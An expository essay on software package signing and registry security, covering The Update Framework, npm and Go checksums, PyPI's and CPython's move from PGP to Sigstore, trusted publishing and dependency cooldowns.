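The researchers then used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate the damage, assuming an attacker could exploit 25 old package versions. If the package manager checked only package signatures, as YUM did, an attacker could have compromised every machine that installed anything. If it checked a signed index, as APT did, the number fell several-fold, to under 500. With a signed index and protection against old copies, it fell to zero. The middle figure is an upper bound, since the researchers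 couldn't tell new installations from updates. They also picked the vulnerable versions at random, whereas a real attacker would look for vulnerabilities in popular packages.

Debian and Ubuntu were partly protected because they served security updates from their own servers instead of relying on mirrors. But popular tools for choosing a faster mirror removed those servers from the settings.

The repair needs only small changes to the index. The installer can refuse any index older than the last one it received, and the distribution can add an expiry date to limit how long a freeze can last. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) reported that most major package managers had started on fixes by February 2009, though some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users. Debian's Release file can now carry an expiry date, after which APT rejects it.

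### The Update Framework

If the index has an expiry date, somebody has to sign it again every few days or hours, so the signing key has to be on a machine connected to the internet, where a thief can reach it. The Update Framework (TUF), which Samuel and Cappos helped to design, deals with this risk by dividing the work among several keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* sets out four required roles, each of which signs its own file.

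| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them have to sign | One stolen key taking over a role that requires several |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users download | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all the targets lists | Combining lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file, with a short expiry | Hiding updates for long |

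A machine looking for updates starts with the small timestamp file. An expired file shows that something is keeping the machine from the latest information. If the file refers to a new snapshot, the machine downloads the snapshot, then any targets lists that have changed, and finally the software itself, checking each against the file before it.

Only the timestamp key has to be online. Someone who steals it can make an old snapshot look current to a machine that has seen nothing newer, but can't add a malicious file. The more important keys can stay offline, and a repository can require signatures from several of them. If the root file lists five keys for a role and sets a threshold of three, a thief has to steal three. The repository can replace stolen keys by issuing a new root file.

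TUF has spread beyond Linux. Docker adopted it for container images, and Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a modified form, according to *Software Update System*. Uptane adapts TUF's division of roles to software updates for cars.

Signing the index uses more bandwidth on a busy public registry, where the index keeps changing as thousands of projects release new versions. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, calculated that existing defences against a return to old versions would make each user download index data two to three times the size of an average package. They proposed a method that uses less bandwidth for such registries.

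### npm and Go

Registries for programming languages have borrowed parts of this approach. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, signs every package that publishers upload. Its signature covers the package's name, version and hash, and protects users if someone alters the file on a mirror or proxy. npm first used PGP signatures. To check one, a developer had to install a separate program, Keybase, and extract the signature from the package's record by hand. On 25 April 2023 npm deprecated these in favour of ECDSA signatures, which are more compact and which npm's own command-line tool can verify.

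The change made checking much easier, but a developer still has to run `npm audit signatures` to do it. npm also signs each version separately instead of signing a list of them all, so a developer can't tell from the signatures that a proxy is hiding a newer version. TUF solves this problem with its timestamp and snapshot files.

Google's Go language has no central registry to which authors upload packages. Its tools fetch code from wherever the author keeps it, usually through a proxy that Google runs. Since 2019, they have also consulted a checksum database by default. The first time anyone requests a version of a public package, the database records its hash in a public log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Every later user's tool compares its download with that record and stops if they differ. This catches changes to a published version, whether made by the author or the proxy, without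 requiring authors to sign anything or users to take any extra steps.

The database doesn't show whether the code it records is safe. The security firm BoostSecurity sums this up in *Don't Go with the flaw* as "integrity, not trust". If the first recorded version is malicious, everyone receives the same malicious version. The firm also warns that the proxy's permanent copies can help attackers hide what they did, because the proxy may keep serving code that no longer appears in the author's repository.

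### If the repository is compromised

The main objection to signing the index is that an intruder who can add a file before the repository computes its hashes gets a valid signature for it. Any registry that signs for publishers has the same weakness. APT's manual says that its system does not defend against a break-in at the master server or the theft of the key that signs the Release file.

One reply is that a distribution can guard a single key far better than thousands of authors can guard theirs. npm recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without revealing the key. An intruder then can't steal the key, though one who controls the signing service can still use it to sign malicious packages until somebody notices. Debian's upload signatures also prevent an outsider who can only send files to the archive from getting them accepted. They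 don't help if the intruder controls the machine that builds the index, because Debian removes the maintainers' signatures before users receive the packages.

A repository that signs a private index could show one user a different list from everyone else's. Go's log is public, and the user's tool accepts only entries that everyone else can see, so an operator targeting one user would have to leave evidence in public.

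The strongest reply comes from The Update Framework (TUF), in which the most important keys need not be on the repository's server. Its specification lists limiting the damage from a stolen key as a goal. The targets role can also delegate by naming a separate key that must sign all files under a certain path. If a project holds the key for its own files, an intruder on the server can't forge a release of that project. But the project then has to protect that key and may lose it, and signing the index was supposed to spare authors that burden.

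## The case for keys held by each publisher

PGP's defenders think publishers should accept the burden of keeping their own keys. If an author signs a release on their own computer with a key nobody else has, an intruder or staff member at the registry can replace the file but can't make a matching signature. A user who already has the author's public key can download the file from anywhere and check that it hasn't been changed.

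Authors, users and Linux packagers objected when PyPI dropped PGP signatures in 2023 and when CPython decided to do the same in 2024. Their objections are the fullest recent case for keys held by each publisher.

### Trusting a person instead of a company

One participant in the discussion of *PEP 761*, the CPython proposal, compared PGP to SSH keys, which people accept one by one when they log in to servers, and Sigstore to the web, where a central authority decides which certificates to issue. With PGP, the participant wrote, "you can choose to trust the person signing the data individually". It can be hard to judge whether a key is genuine, but relying on a certificate authority only hands that job to a third party, which may do it badly.

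To sign with Sigstore, a developer normally logs in to an account with a company such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Barker, in *Thoughts on PyPI, PGP and Sigstore*, objected to making open-source security depend even more on a "platform oligopoly", and saw no way to limit the damage if someone takes over an account or the provider itself. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article gave the example of a project that uses one GitHub account both to publish its code and to prove its identity to Sigstore. A thief who gets into that account can do both, but would still lack a PGP key that the author kept elsewhere.

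Another reader replied that a thief can also steal a PGP key and use it unnoticed for years. Nobody can force the owner to protect the key with a second factor, while the large providers offer one and watch for suspicious logins.

*PEP 761* concedes that Sigstore "depends more on centralized infrastructure" than PGP does. But it argues that CPython's developers already rely on some of the services involved, and that these services have more resources for looking after keys than any single volunteer.

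Kalu and Davis's point about files that leave the registry also favours publishers' signatures. But they define signing broadly enough to include entries in a transparency log, so their argument holds whether or not the publisher keeps a long-lived key.

### Checking one signature from PyPI

In 2016, PyPI stored an author's signature for a Python library in a small .asc file. The signature identified the key that made it but didn't contain the key, so a user who wanted to check the library had to find the key first.

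People usually looked for a publisher's key on a keyserver, a public directory to which anyone could upload keys. PyPI also let package authors put a key's short ID in their profiles. But Stufft (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, warned that an attacker could generate keys until one had the same short ID as the author's. Warsaw (2016), who packaged Python software for Debian and signed every upload to PyPI, replied in the same thread that if PyPI offered a way to get signing keys, he had "no idea how to do that".

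The user then has to decide whether the key belongs to the author. PGP used a web of trust for this. People met, often at conferences, checked one another's passports and signed one another's keys. If a user has checked Alice's key in person, trusts her judgement, and sees that she has signed Bob's key, they can accept Bob's key without meeting him.

GPG lets users record how far they trust each person, with levels such as marginal and full. According to *SoK* (2020), a review of PGP's standards, users interpret these levels differently, and the web of trust creates much the same kind of trust as a centralised system. A user who has never met anyone in the web has no chain of signatures to follow. An attacker can also create many fake identities that sign one another's keys.

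Donald Stufft thought PGP had a more basic problem. A signature could show that he had signed a package, but not that he was allowed to release it. His valid signature on requests, a popular library that belonged to other people, should count for no more than an invalid one. To reject such a signature, the user needs a list of which keys may sign which packages. If PyPI supplies the list, an intruder there can change it along with the file, so the user still has to trust PyPI.

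Even if the user solves all this and saves the right key, the next release may be signed with a different one. Smith (2016) said that the numerical library NumPy signed its uploads but regularly changed release managers and never told users which key to expect. Smith called this "almost pure cargo cult security", but saw some use for signatures in rare cases. For example, Smith would trust a release of the requests library signed with Stufft's key more than one signed with a key that had just appeared.

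Users had to do all of this by hand. Stufft estimated that 99% of PyPI's download traffic came from programs that never checked signatures, including the standard installer, pip. Adding the check to pip would have meant shipping a copy of GPG for every operating system, which Stufft ruled out partly because of GPG's licence. PyPI didn't check signatures when authors uploaded them either, so it could store broken ones indefinitely. Stufft said nobody ran into this problem because nobody validated the signatures.

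### The keyservers fail

Finding keys soon became harder. Anyone could add signatures to anyone else's key on the main network of keyservers, and the servers never deleted anything. In 2019 an attacker added so many junk signatures to the published keys of two OpenPGP designers that software could no longer process them, as *SoK* describes. In response, GPG was changed to ignore other people's signatures by default on keys it fetched from keyservers. This protected users from the attack but cut them off from the web of trust.

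European privacy law also gave people a right to have their data deleted, but the network couldn't delete it. Its maintainers shut it down in June 2021, according to a participant in the *PEP 761* discussion. The most popular replacement, keys.openpgp.org, checks that whoever uploads a key controls the email address on it. But it distributes only the owner's signatures, so a user can't learn from it who else has vouched for the key.

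Communities that still relied on PGP found their own ways to manage keys. The Linux kernel's developers began maintaining their own web of trust in 2019. Packagers for the Arch Linux distribution check many PGP signatures, and McRae (2022) proposed in *RFC Final Comment Period* that authors' keys be stored beside each package's build instructions, because the keyservers had become "increasingly brittle".

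### PyPI withdraws in stages

In May 2016 Stufft proposed removing PGP from PyPI. Warsaw wanted PyPI to make the keys easier to find instead. Smith agreed with Stufft about the signatures but worried about headlines that PyPI was dropping package security, and suggested leaving the feature alone until a replacement was ready. PyPI kept PGP for the time being.

The argument resumed in March 2017, when Debian developer Ben Finney asked in *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* whether signed packages could become the norm. Ian Cordasco, who maintained the upload tool Twine, refused to make authors learn GPG, create a key and protect it just to publish "their tiny little first package".

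Another developer, Glyph Lefkowitz, argued in the same thread that making signatures compulsory could reduce security. PyPI already protected downloads with an encrypted connection, so a PGP signature helped only if a packager trusted the author directly, which required talking to the author about their keys. If every package came with a signature, packagers would be tempted to skip that conversation and take the key from the author's PyPI account. They would then be trusting PyPI again, with more complicated software in between.

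PyPI moved to a new website in 2018 and stopped showing signatures on its pages. In *GPG signatures invisible in new PyPI*, Harihareswara (2018) told a Debian developer who relied on the signatures that programs could still find them through PyPI's API. Scott K (2018), in *the new PyPI, coming next month*, asked on a Debian mailing list what would replace GPG for checking that uploaded code was intact. Stufft had expected pip to use The Update Framework, but PyPI eventually built the replacement for GPG on Sigstore.

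In May 2023 PyPI began silently discarding new signatures. Twine still had its signing options, according to *Deprecate (and eventually remove) PGP/GPG support?*, so an author could sign a release and upload it without seeing an error. The issue tracker Roundup had to rewrite its release instructions and find somewhere else to host its signatures.

PyPI said existing signatures should remain available, but it later changed how users could download them. Linux packagers had been adding .asc to a package's address to get its signature, and this stopped working. Arch Linux's *Fix reproducibility of packages broken by PyPI removing signature files* lists 19 packages that packagers had to repair. In *Sources for Python packaging*, Runge (2023) proposed that Arch stop using PyPI as its default source for Python code, partly because of the lost signatures and partly because packages on PyPI often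 lacked the licence files or tests that packagers needed.

Some users objected to the removal on principle. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one argued that it didn't matter how few authors signed, because anyone who had verified a few authors' keys could limit themselves to those authors' packages, and PyPI had taken that option away. Others in the discussion pointed out that authors could still publish signatures on their own sites. Barker thought PyPI's support for PGP was poor but should have stayed until a replacement was ready. The replacement was still unfinished in October 2024, 17 months after the removal.

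### The 2023 audit

Stufft justified the removal with an audit by William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits, dated 19 May 2023. The previous three years' signatures, about 50,000 in all, were made with 1,069 keys. Users could "meaningfully" verify only 36% of those keys, or about 385. Another 30% or so were missing from the major keyservers, and the rest had expired or carried no reliable name. Stufft calculated that even if the 385 usable keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files.

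The 36% is a share of keys, and one key may sign thousands of files, so the share of signatures that users could check may have been quite different. The audit may undercount usable keys because it covered only those on keyservers. The main keyserver network had shut down two years earlier, and some users may have got keys from a project's website or directly from the author. The audit may also overcount usable keys, because it counted a key as usable if it had a valid name attached. Anyone can make a key in any name, so a user would still have had to find out whether the name was genuine.

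The audit measured whether people could check signatures, not how many tried. PyPI inferred that few tried, which is reasonable because two keys in three didn't work and regular users would probably have complained. But a small group, such as Linux packagers, may still have checked signatures with keys they already had.

### Whether PyPI's neglect was to blame

Defenders replied that publishers had stopped signing because PyPI kept hinting that it would drop the feature. One participant in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* said this was why OpenStack, a large cloud-software project, had put its signatures on a separate site.

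Messages from the time support this account. OpenStack was planning to sign its releases automatically when Stufft made the 2016 proposal. Stanley (2016) replied that the project would probably skip the PyPI part if PyPI dropped signatures, because it already had somewhere else to publish them. By 2017, according to Finney, some authors were citing the 2016 discussion when they refused requests for signed releases. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries and concluded that PyPI's reduced emphasis on signatures had lowered the rate of signing.

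The figures give the argument only limited support. In 2016, when PyPI's pages still showed signatures, 27,931 of its 591,919 files had one, or 4.7%. The later share was only 0.3% because the number of unsigned files had grown much faster than signing had. Authors uploaded about 50,000 signatures in the three years before the audit, compared with 27,931 in PyPI's whole history up to 2016. PyPI's attitude may have put off new signers, but more than 95% of files were already unsigned before it hid the feature.

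PyPI's neglect also doesn't explain why the keys were so hard to use, since PyPI didn't bring down the keyservers or cause authors' keys to expire. At Maven Central, the main Java registry, PGP signatures are compulsory and almost every package has one, yet Schorlemmer and colleagues found that nearly a third of the signatures were faulty or could not be verified. More encouragement from PyPI would probably have produced more signatures, but users would still have had to find the right keys and decide whether to trust them.

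### Python stops signing its own releases with PGP

PGP had a better chance with CPython, which has a few well-known release managers. Brockmeier reports that users complained when the project once stopped providing PGP signatures for its Windows and Mac versions. Core developer Steve Dower considered those signatures redundant, because both systems have their own signature checks, and said the project had brought them back only because people shouted. The complaints show that some people wanted the signatures, but not how many checked them.

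PGP signing was a burden on Python's release managers, who are volunteers. Each one looks after several versions of Python, from the first test releases until support ends, and has to keep a private key safe throughout. *Python and Sigstore* (Larson, 2024) puts this period at seven years or more. With Sigstore, a release manager logs in and clicks a button during each release. Larson, the security developer at the Python Software Foundation, made this the main reason for proposing *PEP 761* and deliberately avoided arguing that PGP was insecure.

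CPython had published both PGP and Sigstore signatures since 2022. Larson thought this was holding Sigstore back, because Linux distributions had no reason to build tools for it while PGP signatures were still being published. *PEP 761* proposes ending PGP signatures. Several distributions weren't ready. Fedora's builds couldn't download a prebuilt verification program, so its packagers would first have to build one. Gentoo developer Sam James asked for one more release cycle with both kinds of signature. But another Gentoo developer, Michał Górny, had patches for checking Sigstore signatures ready three days after Larson posted the draft.

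Python's Steering Council approved the proposal on 6 November 2024, and it is now in force. Versions older than 3.14 keep their PGP signatures until support ends, which is October 2029 for Python 3.13. The council can postpone the end of PGP signatures for later versions, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Larson called the decision a win for the volunteers who manage releases.

### Publisher keys in Linux packaging

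Publishers' keys work best for people who take the same software from the same authors for years. Once a Linux packager has stored an author's key, a tool such as Debian's uscan can warn the packager if a later release is signed with a different key. Stufft said Debian's packagers often responded to the warning by turning off the check or accepting the new key blindly. Warsaw described trying to find out who had the new key and why. This was "not wonderful", but Warsaw thought it worth doing because keys rarely changed.

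Arch packagers list the accepted keys in each package's build instructions. Runge (2024), in *Upstream Package Sources*, proposed stricter rules for changing them. Under these rules, a developer who has been signing a project's releases must vouch for a successor's key before the successor takes over. If a release is signed with a key that nobody has vouched for, the packager must hold back the update until the project explains. This helps with the problem Stufft raised in 2016, because the packager learns from the project itself who may sign its releases, without relying on PyPI.

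A project can also make key changes routine. A participant in the *PEP 761* discussion described a large open-source community whose administrators replace the release key twice a year and sign each new key with the old one. They keep the master key in encrypted storage and give the automated release system a secondary key that can only sign. Release managers never handle a key, and other developers review every release in public before the system signs it. The participant said this depended on having enough administrators who understood the tools, and doubted that CPython had them. Few of the volunteers who publish on PyPI would have such a team.

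Runge also limits how much weight packagers should give a good signature. Some authors release a specially prepared archive instead of the code in their public repository. In March 2024, an Arch security advisory showed that malicious code could hide in such an archive. If packagers have to choose between a signed archive of this kind and unsigned code whose history anyone can inspect, Runge recommends the unsigned code.

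## The case for logged identities instead of long-lived keys

PGP required authors to guard a private key for years and users to find the matching public key, and on PyPI both often failed. Steindler (2025), in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, attributes the difficulty of signing in general to the same work of protecting private keys, distributing public ones and replacing them. Supporters of identity-based signing conclude that people will never be good at looking after keys, so a signing system shouldn't require it. In their approach, publishers prove who they are through an existing account, sign with a key that exists for minutes, and leave a public record of the signature.

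A key that is deleted after signing can't later be stolen, lost, or left to expire on a keyserver. Users don't have to look up a key, because the signature comes with a certificate that gives the signer's name in readable form. PyPI's technical documentation contrasts "Alice signed for foo" with a statement about key 0x1234. Publishers still have to protect their accounts, but they had to do that anyway, since anyone who takes over a project's GitHub account can change its code.

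People who have switched to logged identities mostly like them. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of them at organisations that used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said that signing and verifying each took one command. But the sample leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts in the field and some participants had helped to build Sigstore.

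### Signing one file with Sigstore

On 6 November 2024, a demonstration project called sampleproject released version 4.0.0 on PyPI. PyPI's documentation takes apart the attestation for one of its files, which shows how a Sigstore signature comes about:

1. The project's release workflow starts on GitHub's servers and obtains an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow and branch is running. (A person signing by hand logs in to an account instead.)
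2. The signing program generates a new key pair. It sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow release.yml in the repository pypa/sampleproject. The certificate is valid from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 GMT.
4. The program writes a statement containing the file's name and SHA-256 hash, and signs it with the private key.
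5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate at 22:37:08 and returns a signed proof of the entry.
6. The program discards the private key. The workflow uploads the file to PyPI along with the statement, signature, certificate and proof.

The certificate expired ten minutes after Fulcio issued it, but users may want to check the file years later. The log entry's timestamp makes this possible by showing that the signature existed one second into those ten minutes. If a thief somehow recovered the private key the next day, the log entry for any new signature would be dated after the certificate expired.

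The log also reduces how much users have to trust Fulcio. A dishonest or hacked certificate authority could issue a certificate in any project's name. But the user's software also requires a log entry, so the forger has to publish the false certificate where the real project can find it.

Rekor makes entries hard to alter by arranging them in a tree of hashes. The proof for sampleproject contains 12 hashes, which a program combines in order with the entry's own hash. The result should match the root hash, a single value that Rekor had signed and that depended on all 25,232,885 entries then in the tree. Changing an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier signed root could prove it.

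### Checking the signature

To verify the file, a user's program has to establish four things:

- The certificate comes from Sigstore, and the signature dates from the ten minutes when it was valid.
- The certificate names the identity that the user expects.
- The public key in the certificate matches the signature on the statement.
- The name and hash in the statement match the downloaded file.

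PyPI says that the program should stop if any check fails. The identity comparison is the easiest check to leave out, but the others offer little protection without it, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio. An attacker could copy sampleproject into a new repository, add a backdoor and sign the result with a workflow there. The certificate, log entry, signature and hash would all be valid. Only the repository's name would be wrong, and the program can't detect that unless someone has configured it to expect pypa/sampleproject.

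PyPI describes two ways to decide which identity to expect. The user can find out beforehand which workflow publishes the package, or the program can accept the identity on the first release it downloads and flag any later release that has a different one. Android does much the same as the second method with app signing keys. The second method requires no research but doesn't protect the first download.

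The user also has to decide how exact the match should be. PyPI accepts a publish attestation only from the workflow that the project registered. For SLSA provenance, a standard description of a file's build process, it accepts any workflow in the same repository, because projects often build a package in one workflow and upload it in another. PyPI suggests that users who need a stricter rule apply their own.

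### How PyPI came to use Sigstore

PyPI's attestations grew out of trusted publishing, which it introduced in April 2023 to deal with stolen upload tokens. A build workflow used to keep a token, in effect a password, to upload new versions unattended. Anyone who copied the token could upload too. With trusted publishing, a project's maintainers register once with PyPI which workflow may release it. At each release, the workflow presents an identity token from GitHub or another build service. PyPI checks the token against its record and returns a short-lived upload token that works only for that project.

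*Attestations*, by Trail of Bits, the security firm that did much of the work, explains how trusted uploads led to signing. With each trusted upload, PyPI received a signed identity token that identified the file's source repository and workflow. PyPI couldn't publish the token, which is a secret credential and may contain personal data. It could have published a summary, but users would have had to trust PyPI that the summary was accurate. Fulcio accepts the same tokens and issues certificates that anyone can check, so the workflow could sign the package without any new keys or accounts.

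PyPI opened attestations to all projects in 2024, under a standard called PEP 740. Its designers had the failures of PGP in mind, so PyPI verifies every attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. The identity in the certificate must also match a trusted publisher registered for the project. This match proves that the signer was allowed to release the package, which Stufft found that PGP signatures did not do.

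Package authors have to do very little to publish attestations. The official PyPI publishing workflow for GitHub has produced them by default since 29 October 2024, so projects that already used it with trusted publishing only needed a current version of the workflow. Sigstore credits this default for the quick early uptake.

PEP 740 covers what PyPI does but does not define how installers such as pip should check an attestation. Trail of Bits admitted that users "still need to trust PyPI itself" until installers check attestations, and called this unacceptable as a final state. The firm was working on a plugin for pip. It also wanted projects to record expected identities in their lockfiles, which already list the exact versions and hashes of their packages, so that an installer could catch any change in identity.

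npm had added provenance in 2023, also using Sigstore. A publisher had to request it with an extra option when uploading. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced that npm would generate provenance automatically for packages released through trusted publishing, unless the publisher opted out. Provenance remained unavailable for packages built from private repositories.

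### Trusted publishing spreads, and npm restricts tokens

Other registries copied PyPI's login method. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* lists RubyGems as adopting it in December 2023, crates.io (for Rust) and npm in July 2025, and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET) in September 2025. GitHub, which runs npm and belongs to Microsoft, had meant to let npm publishers adopt the method at their own pace.

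On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that got into npm through maintainers' compromised accounts and added malicious install scripts to popular packages. The scripts stole npm tokens and other secrets, which the worm could use to spread further. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. In response to the attack, it then announced that it would limit publishers to three ways of releasing a package: by hand with two-factor authentication, with a token that lasted seven days, or through trusted publishing.

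In practice GitHub was more lenient. Its *npm security update* (2025) limited publishing tokens to 90 days and let automated workflows use tokens that skip the second factor. It gave publishers until 19 November to replace their older "classic" tokens, but GitHub did not revoke those tokens until 9 December (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). From then on, publishers who logged in to npm from the command line got a two-hour session instead of a long-lived token.

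Tokens that skip two-factor checks were still a weak point because a thief with one could create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package. GitHub blocked both actions in July 2026 and set a target of January 2027 for stopping these tokens from publishing directly (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). They will still be able to stage a release. According to *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), npm introduced staging in May 2026. A staged package goes to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

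Some projects had kept tokens because trusted publishing lacked features they needed. A package could have only one trusted workflow, which was awkward for projects that released test versions separately. GitHub lifted that limit in September (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Later that month, it let trusted workflows change which version npm labels as the latest, a task that had also required a token (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

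Without a stored secret, security depends on the registry's record of who may publish. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Bloom Security found in npm's record. When a maintainer registered a repository as a trusted publisher, npm stored the repository's name but ignored its permanent ID number until the first successful release. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, an attacker could claim the old name and publish the package without stealing anything.

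Bloom Security reported the flaw in June 2026. Since October, a new trusted publisher expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to release a version. That release ties the publisher to the repository's permanent ID. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced a fix for a similar problem affecting cloud services that trust its workflows. It would add permanent IDs to the identity stated in its tokens so that the new owner of a recycled name could not inherit the old owner's access. Identity-based signing replaces a key that nobody recognises with a readable name, but that name can later belong to someone else.

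### What people still find difficult

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines where users run into trouble, using about 3,900 GitHub discussions of bugs and requests from November 2021 to November 2025. The discussions concerned five systems: Sigstore, OpenPubKey, Notary v2, Keyfactor and HashiCorp Vault. Two analysts read 180 of them, using 100 to develop categories and 80 to test how well a language model, GPT 5.1, could apply those categories to the rest. The model almost always agreed with the analysts on whether a discussion concerned usability, but agreement on the type of problem was only 62.5%.

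The researchers classed 2,965 discussions, or 76%, as relevant to usability and grouped the problems into four families. A discussion could fall into more than one family, and the shares are percentages of all labels assigned.

| Family | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational friction: setting up, logging in, connecting to other tools | 28.1% | A login method is hard to use in an automated build |
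| Functional gap: a missing feature | 27.1% | A user has to download verification data by hand because the tool doesn't accept a web address |
| Cognitive friction: unclear instructions or messages | 26.2% | Verification fails, and only the debugging output reveals that the identity didn't match |
| Functional reliability: unexpected behaviour, slowness, security worries | 18.6% | A service advertises a signature type that then fails |

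Reported problems arose most often in command-line tools (19.4% of problem locations), followed by policies and configuration (14.8%). The researchers conclude that identity-based signing doesn't remove the difficulty of signing but makes it difficult in a different way. Users no longer manage long-lived keys, but they have to understand identities, issuers, certificates and trust policies. One report concerned instructions for Cosign, Sigstore's signing and verification program, that omitted the options for specifying the expected identity and its issuer. Those options protect users from an impostor with a valid certificate.

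The evidence for "shifts" is weaker than the study's title suggests. The study includes no PGP tools, so it can't show whether signing has become easier overall. Nearly half of the usability reports concern Vault, which many organisations use to store passwords and other secrets. The study also counts feature requests as usability problems, and a popular tool will attract many of them. It does establish where the remaining problems are.

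There are signs that signing tools are becoming easier to use. Kalu and colleagues fitted a trend to the monthly number of usability reports for each tool. Reports about Cosign fell by 3.75% a month, which compounds to a drop of about 84% over four years. Reports also fell for Notary v2, Vault and Sigstore's other two components, stayed roughly level for Keyfactor's tools, and rose by 4.1% a month for OpenPubKey. Across all the systems, reports about verification fell faster than those about any other area. The researchers warn that people may report fewer problems because they use a tool less or complain elsewhere, so a falling count doesn't prove that a tool has become easier to use.

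### Dependence, privacy and a shared service

npm's rollout of trusted publishing gave some support to Barker's objection to relying on a "platform oligopoly". At first npm accepted it only from GitHub's and GitLab's own build machines. As npm prepared to revoke classic tokens, CircleCI, a competing build service, told its customers it was still waiting for approval. Its customers with automated releases had to keep replacing tokens every 90 days. According to Optimism's *stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, npm added CircleCI on 6 April 2026.

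Supporters can reply that signers have a growing choice of identity providers, since PyPI also accepts identities from GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState. *PEP 761* points out that developers already rely on some of these services. But GitHub alone can now host a project's code, run its build, vouch for its identity and operate the registry that distributes the result. OpenPubKey lets a signer do without Fulcio, which is why one practitioner in the interview study was considering it, but it still relies on the identity provider.

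Public logs raise more privacy concerns for companies than for open-source projects. A workflow in a public repository reveals little by appearing in a public log, but a company may not want outsiders to learn what it is building. Six interview participants had concerns about Rekor, and five of them mentioned privacy. One participant's organisation had stayed with PGP partly for this reason. A company can run its own copy of Sigstore with a private log, but only two participants had managed to deploy one, and others complained about poor documentation and cost. Keeping the log private also loses some of the benefit, since outsiders can't inspect it for false certificates.

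Four participants had run into the public service's limits on how many signatures they could make, and one of them said it couldn't handle the volume his company needed. Several wanted to verify software on networks with no internet connection. One saw little value in a log entry if he couldn't prove it existed without contacting Rekor. PyPI's attestations largely solve this problem, because the log's proof travels with the signature and a program that already has Sigstore's public keys can check it offline. To sign, however, a publisher needs the identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor to be working at the moment of release, whereas somebody with a PGP key can sign on a disconnected laptop.

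A log helps catch false certificates only if somebody reads it. Kalu and colleagues noticed that participants said very little about monitoring Fulcio's or Rekor's records, and the one who raised it complained about the effort. A project that doesn't check the logs for its own name may never learn that someone else has signed with it.

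## The case for securing the registry instead of signing

Identity-based signing still requires users to specify which signer they expect and projects to monitor the log. Sceptics doubt that this work is worthwhile on a public registry. Users already trust the registry to send the right file, an encrypted connection protects the file in transit, and a recorded hash exposes any later change. The sceptics would rather have registries protect publishers' accounts and remove malware, and have users wait a few days before installing a new release.

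### Trusting the registry

Glyph Lefkowitz made the central argument in *GnuPG signatures on PyPI*. Downloads from PyPI use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which also verifies that the user's machine has reached the real server. Lefkowitz therefore considered each download already signed by the Python Software Foundation, which "you already have to trust anyway because that's where Python comes from".

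In the same thread, Nick Coghlan argued that Linux distributions could get many of the same benefits by recording the hashes of PyPI's releases and reporting any that changed. A publisher's signature would add protection only if an intruder controlled PyPI, and only for releases nobody had seen before. Even then, Coghlan thought, publishers could post a list of expected hashes somewhere PyPI couldn't alter it.

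Sceptics also point to the attacks that registries actually face. In 2019, Python developers debated a plan for PyPI to sign its index with TUF in *PEP 458*, a discussion that Trishank opened. A member of Python's security team said there that reports of malicious or lookalike packages came in every week. By 4 December, the team already had four email threads about them that month. Another participant said that packages uploaded in the normal way made up "100% of the malicious packages we're aware of". PyPI would have signed those packages along with the rest. But this was an argument against signing the index, and one critic in the thread wanted publishers to sign packages so that users could judge a package by who had uploaded it.

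Nobody in the discussion knew of an attacker altering files on PyPI's servers, but a PyPI maintainer replied that similar registries had been less lucky. Kalu and Davis describe two cases at RubyGems, the Ruby registry. In 2013 an intruder broke in through a flaw in its web software, and the operators had to rebuild the service and verify its packages. In 2016 the operators found a bug that could have let someone replace certain packages. Registry break-ins are much rarer than malicious uploads, but one can put every package on the registry at risk.

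Publishers' signatures protect users from a registry break-in only if nearly all publishers sign. A participant in the 2014 debate *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI* gave the example of a user who installs 100 files, 99 of them signed. An attacker who controls PyPI can still reach that user through the unsigned one. The participant preferred to have PyPI hold the signing keys itself, which would cover every file.

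In *Signatures are like backups*, Gaynor argues that a signature nobody verifies is as worthless as a backup nobody restores. Gaynor complains that designers work on producing signatures and neglect the harder problem of deciding which key to trust for which package, but does not oppose signing itself.

Registries can improve their own security without solving that problem. Stufft says one of PyPI's key promises is that only the people associated with a project can change it, and gives this as a reason for two-factor login. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, sets out four levels of maturity for registries in its *Principles for Package Repository Security*. Level 1 requires, among other things, an installer that lets users pin packages by hash or version.

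### Waiting before installing

A thief may still get into a well-protected account. The sceptics' answer is a waiting period, or cooldown, during which the installer ignores a new release. William Woodruff, who had audited PyPI's PGP keys, made the case for it in November 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that an attacker often has only a few hours before somebody spots the malicious release and the registry removes it. Users are most at risk if they automatically install updates on the day of release.

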